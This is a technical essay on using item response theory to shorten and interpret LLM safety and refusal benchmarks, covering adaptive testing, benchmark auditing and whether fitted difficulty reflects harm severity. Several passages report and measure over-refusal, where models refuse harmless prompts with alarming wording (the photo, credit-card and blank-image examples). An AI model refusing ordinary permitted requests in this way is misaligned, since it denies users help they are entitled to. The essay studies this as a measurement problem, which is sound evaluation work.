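The makers of tinyBenchmarks sorted items with similar item response parameters into clusters and kept one item from each. A new model answers only those items. The evaluator estimates its θ from the answers, and then fills in the skipped items with the probabilities that the fitted curves give:

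predicted score = (Σ x over items asked + Σ P(θ) over items skipped) / N,

where N is the size of the full test. The final prediction blends this figure with a simpler one, the average score on the chosen items, weighted by the size of each item's cluster. The makers of metabench started from the records of more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks. They divided the range of abilities into bins, picked the most informative item for each bin, and used a regression to convert the short test's results into full scores.

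In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) questioned whether predicting full scores from a few items requires an item response model. They treated each item as an input to a regression and the full score as the output. Trained on 30 models and given 5% of the items, a regression on single answers and pairs of answers predicted full scores and rankings better than tinyBenchmarks did. Using this regression in place of tinyBenchmarks' own prediction step also improved tinyBenchmarks. With only 15 models, tinyBenchmarks' item selection gave the lowest errors. None of these comparisons had enough models for metabench. The regression has no difficulty, discrimination or θ, so a method can predict full scores well without measuring anything like severity or strictness.

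Bowyer and colleagues also advise against giving their short tests to models much weaker or stronger than the models used to build them, since such a model might fail or pass every item. Similarly, a new model far stricter than those used to calibrate a short refusal test may refuse every prompt, and the evaluator then learns only that the model's threshold is below the severity of the mildest prompt.

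Random selection is the obvious rival to all these methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that random subsets often compress a benchmark well but give unstable results, because much depends on which items the evaluator happens to draw. For a model that passes a share p of N items, the score on k random items has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1) ).

If a model passes two-thirds of 400 items, its score on a random 17 of them has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Rankings are steadier than this suggests, because all models answer the same 17 items and a draw of hard items lowers every model's score. Suppose one model passes 70% of the items and another passes 50%, and the first passes every item the second does. The standard deviation of the gap between their scores is then about 10 points, compared with 16 if each model had its own random draw.

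### Adaptive testing

A fixed short test wastes some prompts on nearly every model, because a prompt that is informative about a lenient model may be useless for a strict one. Computerized adaptive testing, which educational testing has used for decades, chooses prompts for each respondent separately. Hofmann and colleagues brought it to language models in 2025 under the name Fluid Benchmarking. The evaluator needs a calibrated pool of prompts and then runs a loop:

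1. Set θ to 0, the average of the calibration group.
2. Calculate the information a²P(1 − P) of every unused prompt at the current θ, and give the model the prompt with the highest value.
3. Score the answer and re-estimate θ from all the answers so far.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of prompts or once the standard error is small enough.

Spagliardi and colleagues adopted this loop with a set number of prompts. For step 3 they repeatedly replaced θ with

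θ + (−θ + Σ a(x − P)) / (1 + Σ a²P(1 − P))

until it stopped changing. The sums run over the prompts given so far. The numerator is zero at the most probable θ, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the denominator.

Suppose a pool has one prompt at every half unit of difficulty, each with a discrimination of 2. The loop starts with the prompt at b = 0. If the model refuses, θ rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.75. The most informative prompt is then at b = 0.5. If the model refuses that too, θ rises to 0.90 and the prompt at b = 1 comes next. If it answers, θ falls to 0.16, the standard error is 0.59, and the prompt at b = −0.5 comes next.

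The disadvantage is that different models answer different prompts, so every comparison depends on accurate calibration. The evaluator also has to wait for each score before choosing the next prompt. A fixed short test avoids both problems.

### The two safety studies

Spagliardi and colleagues tried adaptive and fixed short tests on six safety benchmarks, using 29 to 82 models per benchmark. They took the answers for four benchmarks from the HELM Safety leaderboard and ran 29 models on the other two themselves. In each trial, they set aside ten models at random, fitted the 2PL to the rest, and shortened the test. They then measured the rank correlation between the ten models' results on the short test and their scores on the full one, and averaged it over 70 to 100 trials.

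The table shows the agreement at the shortest length tried at which the adaptive test reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice set, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 at about 3,000 items, the longest length tried. At each step, the fixed test adds the item that most reduces the standard errors of the calibration models.

| Test set | Items in full | Items given | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
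| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test used 6 prompts instead of 5,694, a reduction of 99.9%. On the next three sets it cut the number of prompts by between 80% and 95%. These figures compare it with running the full set, and random selection also needs far fewer prompts than that. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts reached an agreement of 0.93, a reduction of 99.3%, so the adaptive test's advantage over random selection there is using 6 prompts rather than a few dozen.

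On HarmBench, choosing prompts at random worked as well as any method based on item response models. This is probably because the models' scores vary so widely that almost any handful of prompts will put them in roughly the right order. Of the 77 models, 19 scored above 95%, while the average in Stewart and colleagues' data, from the same leaderboard, was 67%. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that the models differed too little from one another, which made the set easy to compress. That seems less likely, because small differences make a ranking harder to recover.

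The failure is clearer on SafetyBench, where the adaptive test never reached an agreement of 0.90, while random selection reached it with about 556 items. Item response methods did better than random selection only on very short tests (about 0.71 against 0.46 with 19 items). Ten of the 29 models were set aside, which left only 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. Many items must therefore have looked highly discriminating by chance, and a procedure that selects for high discrimination will choose those first. Selecting items from too narrow a range of difficulty probably contributed too, since a version of the fixed test that drew equally from four difficulty levels reached 0.91.

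Spagliardi and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adaptive selection should help more when discrimination varies more between items. Their results fit this only loosely. Discrimination varied least on SimpleSafetyTests, where the adaptive test still had a clear lead, and it varied a great deal on SafetyBench.

The fitting software may also have weakened these results. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) compared several programs, including their own new one. The R package mirt, a standard tool, failed to converge on four of six leaderboard benchmarks with 2,211 models. Qu and colleagues left the Python package py-irt out of the comparison on real data because it recovered the true values in simulated data much less accurately than the others. Spagliardi and colleagues used py-irt, so better estimates might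 have given their adaptive tests a larger advantage.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far more models to calibrate with, 192 in total. After cleaning, they kept 5,067 of the 5,255 items in their eight test sets. In each of 20 trials, they calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. Their main measure was the error in predicting a model's full score, which is a stricter test than ranking the models correctly. They used a regression to convert short-test results into full scores for both the chosen items and random subsets, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the items.

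Choosing ten prompts adaptively rather than at random lowered the prediction error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the hard part of OR-Bench by 18% to 34%. The rank correlation with the full results was between 0.92 and 0.94. With 25 prompts, the reduction in error was 4% to 21%. With 50 prompts, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight test sets.

Adaptive selection outperformed random selection for longer on the average of all eight sets, with OR-Bench reversed. With 25 prompts, its error was 22% lower than that of a random subset, and random selection needed about 55 prompts to match it. For the ranking, random selection needed 75 to 100 prompts to match the adaptive test with 25. Beyond 100 prompts, there was no clear difference in error.

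Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of the abilities they found behind the eight sets. The test for refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For truthfulness, the error was 0.041 with the fixed test and 0.048 with random items. For harm that depends on context, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.067.

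Whether adaptive testing is worthwhile therefore depends on how much each answer costs. Using ten items instead of 50 saves a substantial amount if human experts grade the answers or each item is a long task for an AI agent. For ordinary prompts, the saving may not justify the work of calibrating the items. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, ran 29 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice items for about $100.

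### Agreement with the full score

Both studies treat the score on the full test as the truth and measure how cheaply a method can recover it. This makes sense for saving money, but it is a poor test of whether item response models can detect a change in a model's refusal threshold. Suppose two models have almost the same refusal rate on a set of flagrantly harmful prompts but quite different thresholds. A method that correctly separated them would score no better on this test, and if it ranked them in a different order from their refusal rates, its agreement with the full-test scores would fall.

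High agreement shows that one number per model summarizes the answers to a test set well. When Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the model to each full test set, the rank correlation between θ and the ordinary safety score was at least 0.97. On AIR-Bench with random prompts, ranking models by θ instead of the raw score made almost no difference. The benefit of the item response model in these experiments came almost entirely from choosing the prompts rather than from scoring them differently. Spagliardi and colleagues report that θ spreads out models whose scores bunch near 100%, but agreement with the full ranking cannot establish that those extra differences are real.

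A short test could also reach an agreement of 0.90 while putting neighboring models in the wrong order. If ten models start in their true order and the first is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every model ends up in the wrong place, but the rank correlation is still 0.94. Successive versions of one model are often next to each other in a ranking, so the test could get all such comparisons wrong.

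An error of 0.047 in predicted scores is nearly five percentage points, about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the four Claude models in Anthropic's results for harmful prompts without a system prompt. A 25-item test can distinguish a lenient model from a strict one, but it can't reliably detect changes as small as that gap.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a short test shares the limits of the full one. Reproducing a benchmark's score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts how safely a model behaves in use, or that the chosen items will stay informative for future models.

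### Finding faulty items

Item response models can also help find mistakes in a test, which a total score hides. Rodriguez and colleagues had already used the upper limit of an item's curve, d in the four-parameter model, to filter out unsolvable items. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) extended this method to search for wrong answer keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics to choosing the better of two responses.

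If the answer key is right, stronger models should match it more often. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which better models generally did better. With those abilities fixed, they fitted each item's curve twice, once with its upper limit at 1 and once at 0. A limit of 0 forces the chance of matching the key to fall as ability rises. The difference in average log-likelihood,

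Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

is positive when the falling curve fits better. Of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95% had wrong keys. A simpler method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, managed 91.5%, and ranking items by low discrimination in a plain 2PL managed 72.5%.

GPT-5.4 decided which keys were really wrong after seeing the judgments of several strong models. This check is not fully independent of the method, because Δℓ also detects disagreement among strong models. The method can also flag an item whose key is right, because the curve falls if weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore present the flagged items as a queue for human review.

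The method needs a fairly large and varied group of models. With 57 of the 114 models, precision among the top 100 items was 97%, almost the same as with the full group. It fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

Land and Bikel had to discard items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and these were common in the safety sections. In the safety part of RewardBench, where a model chooses between a refusal and a helpful reply, their filters removed 185 of 583 items (32%), compared with 9% of items overall. Models agree so widely on the clear cases that their answers cannot be used to audit those items.

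For refusals, the audit would look for prompts that strict models refuse less often than lenient ones. This pattern would not prove that a prompt's label is wrong, because the scale measures strictness rather than correctness. The judge might misclassify the polite refusals of certain models, or the stricter models might also be more capable and correctly treat an alarming question as harmless. In either case, the prompt doesn't belong on the scale in its current form. If the analysis allows only positive discriminations, these prompts will show only a flat curve, so it is worth allowing negative ones too.

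### Using probabilities as well as binary scores

A score of 0 or 1 hides how close the decision was. One model may give the correct option of a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.55 and another 0.99, and both score 1. Takayama and Shimizu fit the 2PL to such probabilities and to binary scores together. They choose the parameters that minimize

−Σ [q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)],

where P is the curve's prediction and q is either the model's probability for the correct answer or its binary score. When every q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary likelihood with its sign reversed. Statisticians call the extension a fractional-response model. It requires that both kinds of data have the same average for a given model and item.

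Probabilities vary less than binary scores with the same average, so fewer models are needed to estimate the items' curves. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations with 100 items and 100 models that had binary scores, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 with binary scores. When they started instead with 100 models that had probabilities, adding some with binary scores at first increased the error, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight. They chose the amount of noise in the simulated probabilities, so the size of the gain might differ in practice.

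They then combined two public sets of results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. One supplied probabilities and the other binary scores, for 6,544 models in all. The 22 models that appeared in both tended to get a higher θ from their binary scores. Much of the difference probably arises because a model at temperature zero always picks its most probable option. If it gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question, its average probability is 0.6 but its binary score is 100%. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into binary scores by taking the most probable option, the two sources agreed much more closely.

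An evaluator can't read the probability of a refusal from a single option in this way, because a refusal is a property of the whole answer. The nearest substitute is to sample several answers to each prompt at a higher temperature and use the share of refusals as q. These shares should not be calibrated together with scores collected at temperature zero. A model that refuses most borderline prompts 60% of the time could refuse nearly all of them at temperature zero, and would then look stricter only because of the change in temperature.

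## Whether a fitted difficulty measures severity

An evaluator can use fitted difficulties to shorten a test without knowing why models refuse some prompts more readily than others. But to say that a model has begun to answer more severe requests, the evaluator has to assume that models refuse more severe prompts more readily. A prompt's severity location (s, the negative of its difficulty b) measures severity only if this assumption holds.

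### Four meanings of severity

A prompt can be severe in at least four senses:

- the harm that a full answer could cause, which depends on how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much the answer adds to what the user could find elsewhere
- how harmful the request looks from its wording
- how severe people judge it to be when someone asks them
- how readily the calibrating models refuse it

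The likelihood contains the models' refusal scores and the unknown θ, a and b, but nothing about what the prompts ask for. Swapping the texts of two prompts, but not their columns of 0s and 1s, would leave every estimate the same. Under the Rasch model, two prompts get the same b whenever the same number of models refused them, as long as every model was scored on both. In that case s is the share of models that refused the prompt, converted to the logit scale.

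Spagliardi and colleagues call their parameters interpretable because fewer models respond safely to items with a higher b. They also found that the fitted curves reproduced each item's share of safe responses with a typical error of at most 0.04. Both checks show that b summarizes the responses well, but a well-fitting item response model of a spelling test would pass them too, so they don't show that prompts with a low b are dangerous.

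For a request for bomb-making instructions, all four senses agree. It's easy to think of cases where they don't.

Suppose someone asks for help stealing a pen from the office and openly calls it theft. An answer would do almost no harm, and few people would rate the request as severe. But a model that has learned to react to stated criminal intent may refuse, and the prompt's s will then be higher than the harm warrants.

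Suppose a question about routine laboratory technique supplies the one step that someone needs to make a pathogen more dangerous. The potential harm is enormous, but the wording looks harmless and most models answer, so s is low. Human ratings may not fix this, because a rater without training in biology would probably miss the danger too.

People see at once that a question about how to blow up a photo of a school for a poster is harmless, but a model that reacts to keywords may refuse it. The question's s will therefore depend on how many such models are in the calibration.

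When a prompt requests the first chapter of a recent novel, the score partly depends on whether the model has memorized the text, as with HarmBench's copyright prompts. The prompt can therefore get a high s because few models have memorized the chapter. Stewart and colleagues note that refusing such requests can still matter, since reproducing protected text can expose a developer to real harm, but they treat it as a different behavior from declining a dangerous request.

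The laboratory question also shows why using s to measure severity in a safety evaluation would be circular. If nearly every model fails to detect the danger, the fit places the question among the mildest prompts. An evaluator who weighted failures by s would then give little weight to answering it, precisely because so many models make the same mistake.

### Dependence on the calibrating models

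Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to the models that produced them and "should not be interpreted as intrinsic properties of the items themselves". Stewart and colleagues likewise present all their results as relative to the models on the HELM Safety leaderboard.

Changing the pool of models may shift every prompt's difficulty by the same amount, which matters little because only differences on the scale have meaning. But it may instead change the order of the prompts, and then the claim that one prompt is more severe than another depends on which models were in the pool.

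Zhang and colleagues report what looks like a common shift in θ. Their main analysis treated 61 configurations as separate respondents, most of them the same 16 models at different sampling settings. When they refitted with one configuration per model, the θ estimates moved by 0.58 on average, but no model moved by more than one rank, and the old and new estimates correlated at 0.999. The difficulties would have to move by a similar amount for the predictions to stay the same. This is a mild test, though, because both pools contained the same 16 models.

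The HELM Safety data contain another apparent shift, with closed models passing 77.6% of the HarmBench items on average and open-weight models passing 50.7%, a gap of about 1.2 logits. Yet when Stewart and colleagues compared closed and open models of equal estimated ability, they found no item on which the two groups clearly differed. Calibrating on closed models alone would therefore give lower difficulties than calibrating on open models alone, but the items would perhaps stay in much the same order.

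When developers have different refusal policies, changing their shares of the model pool can in principle reverse which of two questions is fitted as more severe. Suppose developer A's models refuse a drug question 80% of the time and a medical question 40% of the time, while developer B's models do the reverse. If three-quarters of the pool comes from A, the pool refuses the drug question 70% of the time and the medical question 50%. If three-quarters comes from B, the figures swap. Adjusting for strictness doesn't prevent this, because the two developers are equally strict overall.

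Real model pools differ a great deal in which developers' models they include. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, 17 from OpenAI and 6 from Anthropic. The 81 models in Stewart and colleagues' data include 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic thus supply 12% of the first pool and 40% of the second. Both teams calibrated HarmBench prompts, so comparing their difficulties would be a useful test, although differences in judging would also affect the result.

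Stewart and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal estimated ability differed on 13 of the 398 HarmBench items. All but one of the differences disappeared when they estimated ability separately for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. However, the test could detect only large differences because the groups had just 21 and 11 models.

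Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the order of topics often changes from one configuration to another. For each configuration, they ranked 18 categories of harm by how often it responded safely. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.465, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement between different models may be even lower, since configurations of the same model will tend to agree.

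The fitted s also depends on when the models in the pool were trained. If developers train their next models to stop refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words, those questions will get a lower s in the next calibration, even though their wording and harmfulness have not changed.

### Severity scales in other fields

Some fields call an item's location its severity. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) measures hunger with the Food Insecurity Experience Scale, a set of eight yes-or-no questions. They ask, for example, whether a lack of money or other resources has made people worry about having enough food, skip a meal, or go a whole day without eating. The FAO fits a Rasch model to the answers. Many people report worrying and few report going a whole day without eating, so the question about going a whole day without eating gets a higher location,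 which the FAO calls its severity.

The name is reasonable because people answer about their own hardship, and the questions describe degrees of that hardship. The answers should also fall in this order because households usually economize on the quality of their food before they go without it. The FAO checks the order from country to country. When a question falls in an unusual place in one country, analysts leave it out of the anchor items that tie that country to the global scale.

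An item response model of refusals orders language models by strictness, whereas severity is supposed to describe what might happen to people outside the conversation. Strictness and severity correspond only to the extent that developers have trained models to refuse the most harmful requests first.

Symptom questionnaires are a closer parallel, because an item's location can also differ from how serious an expert would consider the symptom. In depression scales, an item's location is the level of depression at which people typically report the symptom. The item for suicidal thoughts has a high location because mostly severely depressed people report them. But a clinician will follow up on suicidal thoughts whatever the patient's total score, so the item's urgency is not the same as its location.

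Fitted locations have sometimes led experts to revise their views of severity. The American manual of psychiatric diagnosis used to treat alcohol abuse as a milder disorder than alcohol dependence. Item response analyses showed that the criteria for the two disorders were mixed together along a single scale, and the 2013 edition merged them. The data could settle this question because it was about how symptoms are ordered in real patients. A refusal evaluation judges the models' behavior, so that behavior can't also be the standard for which requests are severe.

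### Linking difficulty to severity

To find out how closely s follows severity, an analyst needs a measure of severity that doesn't come from the models' refusals. The analyst can then use an explanatory item response model, which predicts the items' locations from their features. In its Rasch form, for model m and prompt j,

logit P(refuse) = θ_m + s_j,

s_j = γ₀ + γ₁h_j + γ₂w_j + δ_d(j) + u_j.

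Here h is the severity that people assigned to the prompt, w is 1 if the wording is alarming and 0 if it isn't, and δ is a separate constant for each domain, such as drugs or weapons. The residual u is the part of the location that these features don't explain. Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973, an early model of this kind, had no residual, so the features had to explain each location completely, which is unrealistic for refusals.

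It is better to estimate everything together than to use the simpler two-step method of estimating s for every prompt and then running an ordinary regression. The joint fit accounts for the uncertainty in each s. It can also keep prompts that every model refused, because the regression and the assumed spread of the residuals give them a finite location. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the Rasch model is a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression with a random term for each respondent and each item, so standard software can fit it.

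The following table applies the model to the four cases above. All values are invented. Severity runs from 0 to 3, the domain constants are zero, and the fitted equation is s = −2 + 1.5h + 1.0w + u.

| Prompt | Rated severity, h | Alarming wording, w | Predicted s | Observed s | Residual, u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing a pen | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| Laboratory question with a hidden danger | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
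| Blowing up a photo | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| First chapter of a novel | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | +2.5 |

In this example, each additional level of severity multiplies the odds of refusal by about 4.5, and alarming wording multiplies them by 2.7. The laboratory question's large negative residual marks it as a dangerous request that models tend to answer. Models refuse, or seem to refuse, the prompts with positive residuals more often than their severity warrants. The analyst should read the answers before treating these as over-refusals, since the novel's residual may only reflect what the models have memorized. It would be sensible to give copyright its own domain constant or leave it out.

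The models treat the photo question incorrectly, but it has almost no residual because the wording term already accounts for their mistake. Looking only at residuals would miss this error, which affects all alarming wording, so the coefficients need as much attention as the outliers. If γ₂ is large, s partly measures vocabulary.

Severity and wording have to vary separately in the test set. If every dangerous prompt sounds alarming and every harmless one sounds bland, a regression cannot separate the models' reaction to severity from their reaction to wording. The test set therefore needs many dangerous requests in plain language and many harmless ones in alarming language, and most test sets have few dangerous requests in plain language.

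Raters should judge what a full answer would make possible, without seeing how models responded. Specialists should rate prompts whose danger only a specialist would recognize. Errors in the ratings weaken the observed relationship, roughly according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of s × reliability of h).

The difficulties that Zhang and colleagues fitted correlated at 0.985 between two halves of their data. If human severity ratings had a reliability of 0.7, their correlation with these difficulties would be only about 0.83 even if the underlying relationship were perfect. An observed correlation of 0.8 would then be excellent evidence that s measures severity in that pool, while one of 0.4 would mean that most of the variation in s comes from something else.

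In educational testing, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that features of an item's text recover only limited information about how hard medical examinees find it. It also describes work by Razavi and Powers, who had a language model rate mathematics items on 20 features and reading items on 13, and then predicted difficulty from the ratings. The medical study shows a language model the measured difficulties while the model writes its rating rubric. This is sensible when the aim is to explain difficulty, but it would defeat the purpose for refusals, because a rubric derived from refusal rates would describe what models refuse rather than how severe the prompts are.

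### The graded data so far

No published study appears to regress the fitted difficulties of refusal prompts on independent human ratings of severity. Three studies have collected some of the necessary data. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, assembled requests at five levels of harm. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, used trained annotators to grade prompts and responses, and then used GPT-5 to grade a public set. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the MultiJail prompts look.

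| Data | Prompts | Source of the grades | Models answering each prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gondil | 300, each in three wordings | Levels assigned when the set was built | 4 |
| Hu and colleagues, internal set | 1,250 | Human annotators, 0 to 3 in four categories | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues, public set | 600 | GPT-5, on the same scale | 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 315 | GPT-5.2, 1 to 5 for apparent harmlessness | 16, in 61 configurations |

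Gondil's requests cover ten topics, from weapons to privacy, and run from clearly safe (level 1) through borderline (level 3) to clearly harmful (level 5). Refusal rates rise unevenly across the levels. Models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests but 57% of those at level 4, which Gondil calls "likely harmful", a difference of about 6.1 logits. A refusal scale would place these two levels far apart, and most of the borderline requests would drop out of a calibration because no model had refused them. The levels may well be in the right order, but it would be a mistake to treat them as evenly spaced in a regression.

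The requests at level 5, the top level, come from AdvBench, a well-known set published in 2023, whereas the rest of the collection was new. Developers have had years to train on AdvBench or similar prompts, so if models refuse level 5 requests more often than level 4 requests, the difference could reflect familiarity as well as severity.

Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. The design makes that pattern almost inevitable, because with three wordings per request, a model can refuse only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them. These data therefore can't show how steep the item response curves are.

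Hu and colleagues' internal set has the best severity labels. Their annotators wrote prompts to fit definitions of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels, and graded each prompt and response separately. Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 pairs and resolved disagreements with two more reviewers. One of the original annotators labelled the rest. When each prompt is classed by its most severe category, 396 were safe, 236 low, 274 medium and 344 high.

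These labels grade the content of a text rather than the harm an answer could do. One prompt given the highest grade for hate was an insult to the model that contained a slur but didn't ask for anything. Another prompt, a neutral sentence about a historical torture device, was graded safe, but the model's encyclopedic reply was graded medium because it described the injuries. A regression using labels like these would test whether models refuse prompts with graphic or hateful content. Testing whether they refuse requests with dangerous consequences would require a different rating.

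The results do suggest that the regression needs domain terms. When a prompt was harmful in the sexual category, the response was harmful in that category 24.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for self-harm, 8.3% for violence and 7.3% for hate. The gap between sexual content and hate is about 1.4 logits, though some of it may come from a different mix of severity levels in each category. These rates also measure harmful content in the response, and a response without harmful content need not be a refusal.

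Nobody can estimate b from the internal set, because each prompt went to only one model, either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. Microsoft, where the researchers work, also does not release the full data. The public set combines all 450 XSTest prompts with 150 from Do-Not-Answer, and six models responded to every prompt. Six responses are far too few to estimate b for individual prompts. But once someone had labelled the refusals, the responses could support an explanatory model, which pools information across prompts with similar features.

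The grades in the public set are the weak point. When Hu and colleagues checked GPT-5 against their human labels, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.87 for telling harmful prompts from safe ones, but only 0.31 for responses. Language models sorted its 329 errors on responses into types and attributed 143 to overreaction to alarming words. If a language model supplies the severity ratings, h may already contain some of the effect that w is supposed to capture, in which case the regression will overstate how well models track severity.

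Zhang and colleagues avoided this confusion by telling GPT-5.2 to judge only the surface wording of each English prompt. It rated 45 of the 315 prompts (14%) as benign or open to a benign interpretation, although MultiJail's makers present the whole set as adversarial. One of the prompts is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refuses to answer this harmless question has over-refused, so a high s for this prompt would be a sign of bad judgment among the models.

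The researchers found no significant correlation between these ratings and the extra difficulty a prompt has in a particular language. They did not report a comparison between the ratings and the prompts' basic difficulty, which is the comparison that matters here.

Zhang and colleagues' results by category suggest what a comparison with severity might find. Models responded safely to 97.8% of requests for personal information, 94.6% of those about self-harm, 89.0% of those about weapons, 86.9% of those about terrorism and organized crime, and 86.5% of those about child abuse. A severity scale based on these rates would place requests for personal information about 1.9 logits above requests related to child abuse, an order few people would accept. The prompts about child abuse may be less direct, or a few unusual prompts may lower the average, and the explanatory model could separate such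 effects from severity. They have published their responses and code, so the comparison mainly lacks human severity ratings for 315 prompts.

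## When the refusal rate hides a change of threshold

An item response model gives a chance of refusal for each prompt, so it also predicts the refusal rate. For a model with threshold t on N prompts, the expected rate is the average of the prompts' curves:

R(t) = (1/N) Σ σ(a(s − t)).

Differentiating with respect to t gives the effect of a small change in the threshold:

dR/dt = −(1/N) Σ aP(1 − P),

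where P is the chance of refusal on each prompt. Every term in the sum is positive, so a higher threshold always means a lower expected rate. The size of the drop depends on the prompts. When a is 2, a prompt with an even chance of refusal adds 0.5 to the sum, while a prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time adds only 0.02. Raising t by 0.1 would lower the rate by about five percentage points on a set of even-chance prompts, and by 0.2 points on a set of near-certain refusals.

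This derivation assumes that one threshold governs every prompt, that both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and that the curves keep their shape. If any of these fails, the model's behavior can change a lot while the refusal rate stays the same.

### Saturation

Suppose a model's threshold is 0 and the next version's is 1. With a = 2, as in the earlier table of invented prompts, the refusal rate falls from 99.97% to 99.75% on flagrant prompts (s = 4) and from 73% to 27% on borderline ones (s = 0.5). On a test with 95 flagrant prompts and five borderline ones, the overall refusal rate would be 98.6% for the old version and 96.1% for the new one, a difference that a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

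A test with only flagrant prompts is worse at detecting the change. On 400 prompts at s = 4, the expected number of answers rises from 0.13 to 0.99, and the new version has a 37% chance of refusing all 400. The change in logits is the same for flagrant and borderline prompts, so the odds of an answer rise by a factor of 7.4 for both. But an evaluator would need thousands of flagrant prompts to collect enough answers to measure that factor. With only 20 borderline prompts, the expected number of refusals falls from about 15 to about 5.

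Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, provide a real example. They sent 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench to 17 models that accept both images and text, first without an image and then with a blank white image attached. Five of the models have an optional reasoning mode and were tested with it on and off, which made 22 settings. The table shows the refusal rates for three of these settings, with the changes in logits calculated from the percentages.

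| Model | Harmful requests refused, text only → with image | Change in logits | Harmless requests refused, text only → with image | Change in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | −1.0 | 50.8% → 27.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | +0.7 | 50.3% → 77.6% | +1.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | −1.1 | 3.6% → 4.2% | +0.2 |

In the first row, the image lowered refusals by four points on harmful requests and by 23 points on harmless ones, but the two changes are equal in logits. In the second row, an evaluator with only the harmful requests would have seen about ten extra refusals out of 655, even though the model had begun to refuse more than three-quarters of the harmless requests. Both rows look like a change of threshold that is barely visible in the refusal rate for harmful requests. Pixtral's pattern is different, because a change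 of threshold that halved its refusals of harmful requests should also have reduced its refusals of harmless ones.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, as measured by the criterion of signal detection theory. In 14 settings, refusals changed clearly on both sets, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction, as expected if a single threshold had changed.

Several safety tests are close to saturation. Stewart and colleagues set out to analyze four parts of the HELM Safety leaderboard that concern harmful requests. On three of them (Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest), the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench results varied enough to analyze. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, so a ten-point fall on HarmBench would lower a model's overall score by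 only about two points if its other results stayed the same.

Fitting an item response model to saturated data doesn't solve this problem. If both versions refuse all 400 prompts, they get the same θ. But the fitted model can show in advance that the prompts are badly placed, because they provide almost no information at the relevant thresholds. The evaluator can then add borderline prompts before the next version arrives.

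### Opposite changes in two domains

A developer might make a model more lenient about drugs and stricter about weapons. Suppose half the prompts concern drugs and half concern weapons, all with s = 0 and a = 2, and the old threshold was 0 for both topics. The old version refuses half of each group. In the new version, the threshold for drugs rises to 0.5 and the threshold for weapons falls to −0.5. It now refuses 27% of the drug prompts and 73% of the weapons prompts, so the overall refusal rate is still 50%.

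The cancellation is exact only because the prompts are symmetrical about the old threshold. If they all lay at s = 0.5, the overall refusal rate would fall from 73% to 69%, because the rate for weapons prompts would have less room to rise than the rate for drug prompts would have to fall. A reader would then see a small move towards leniency and miss the two larger changes.

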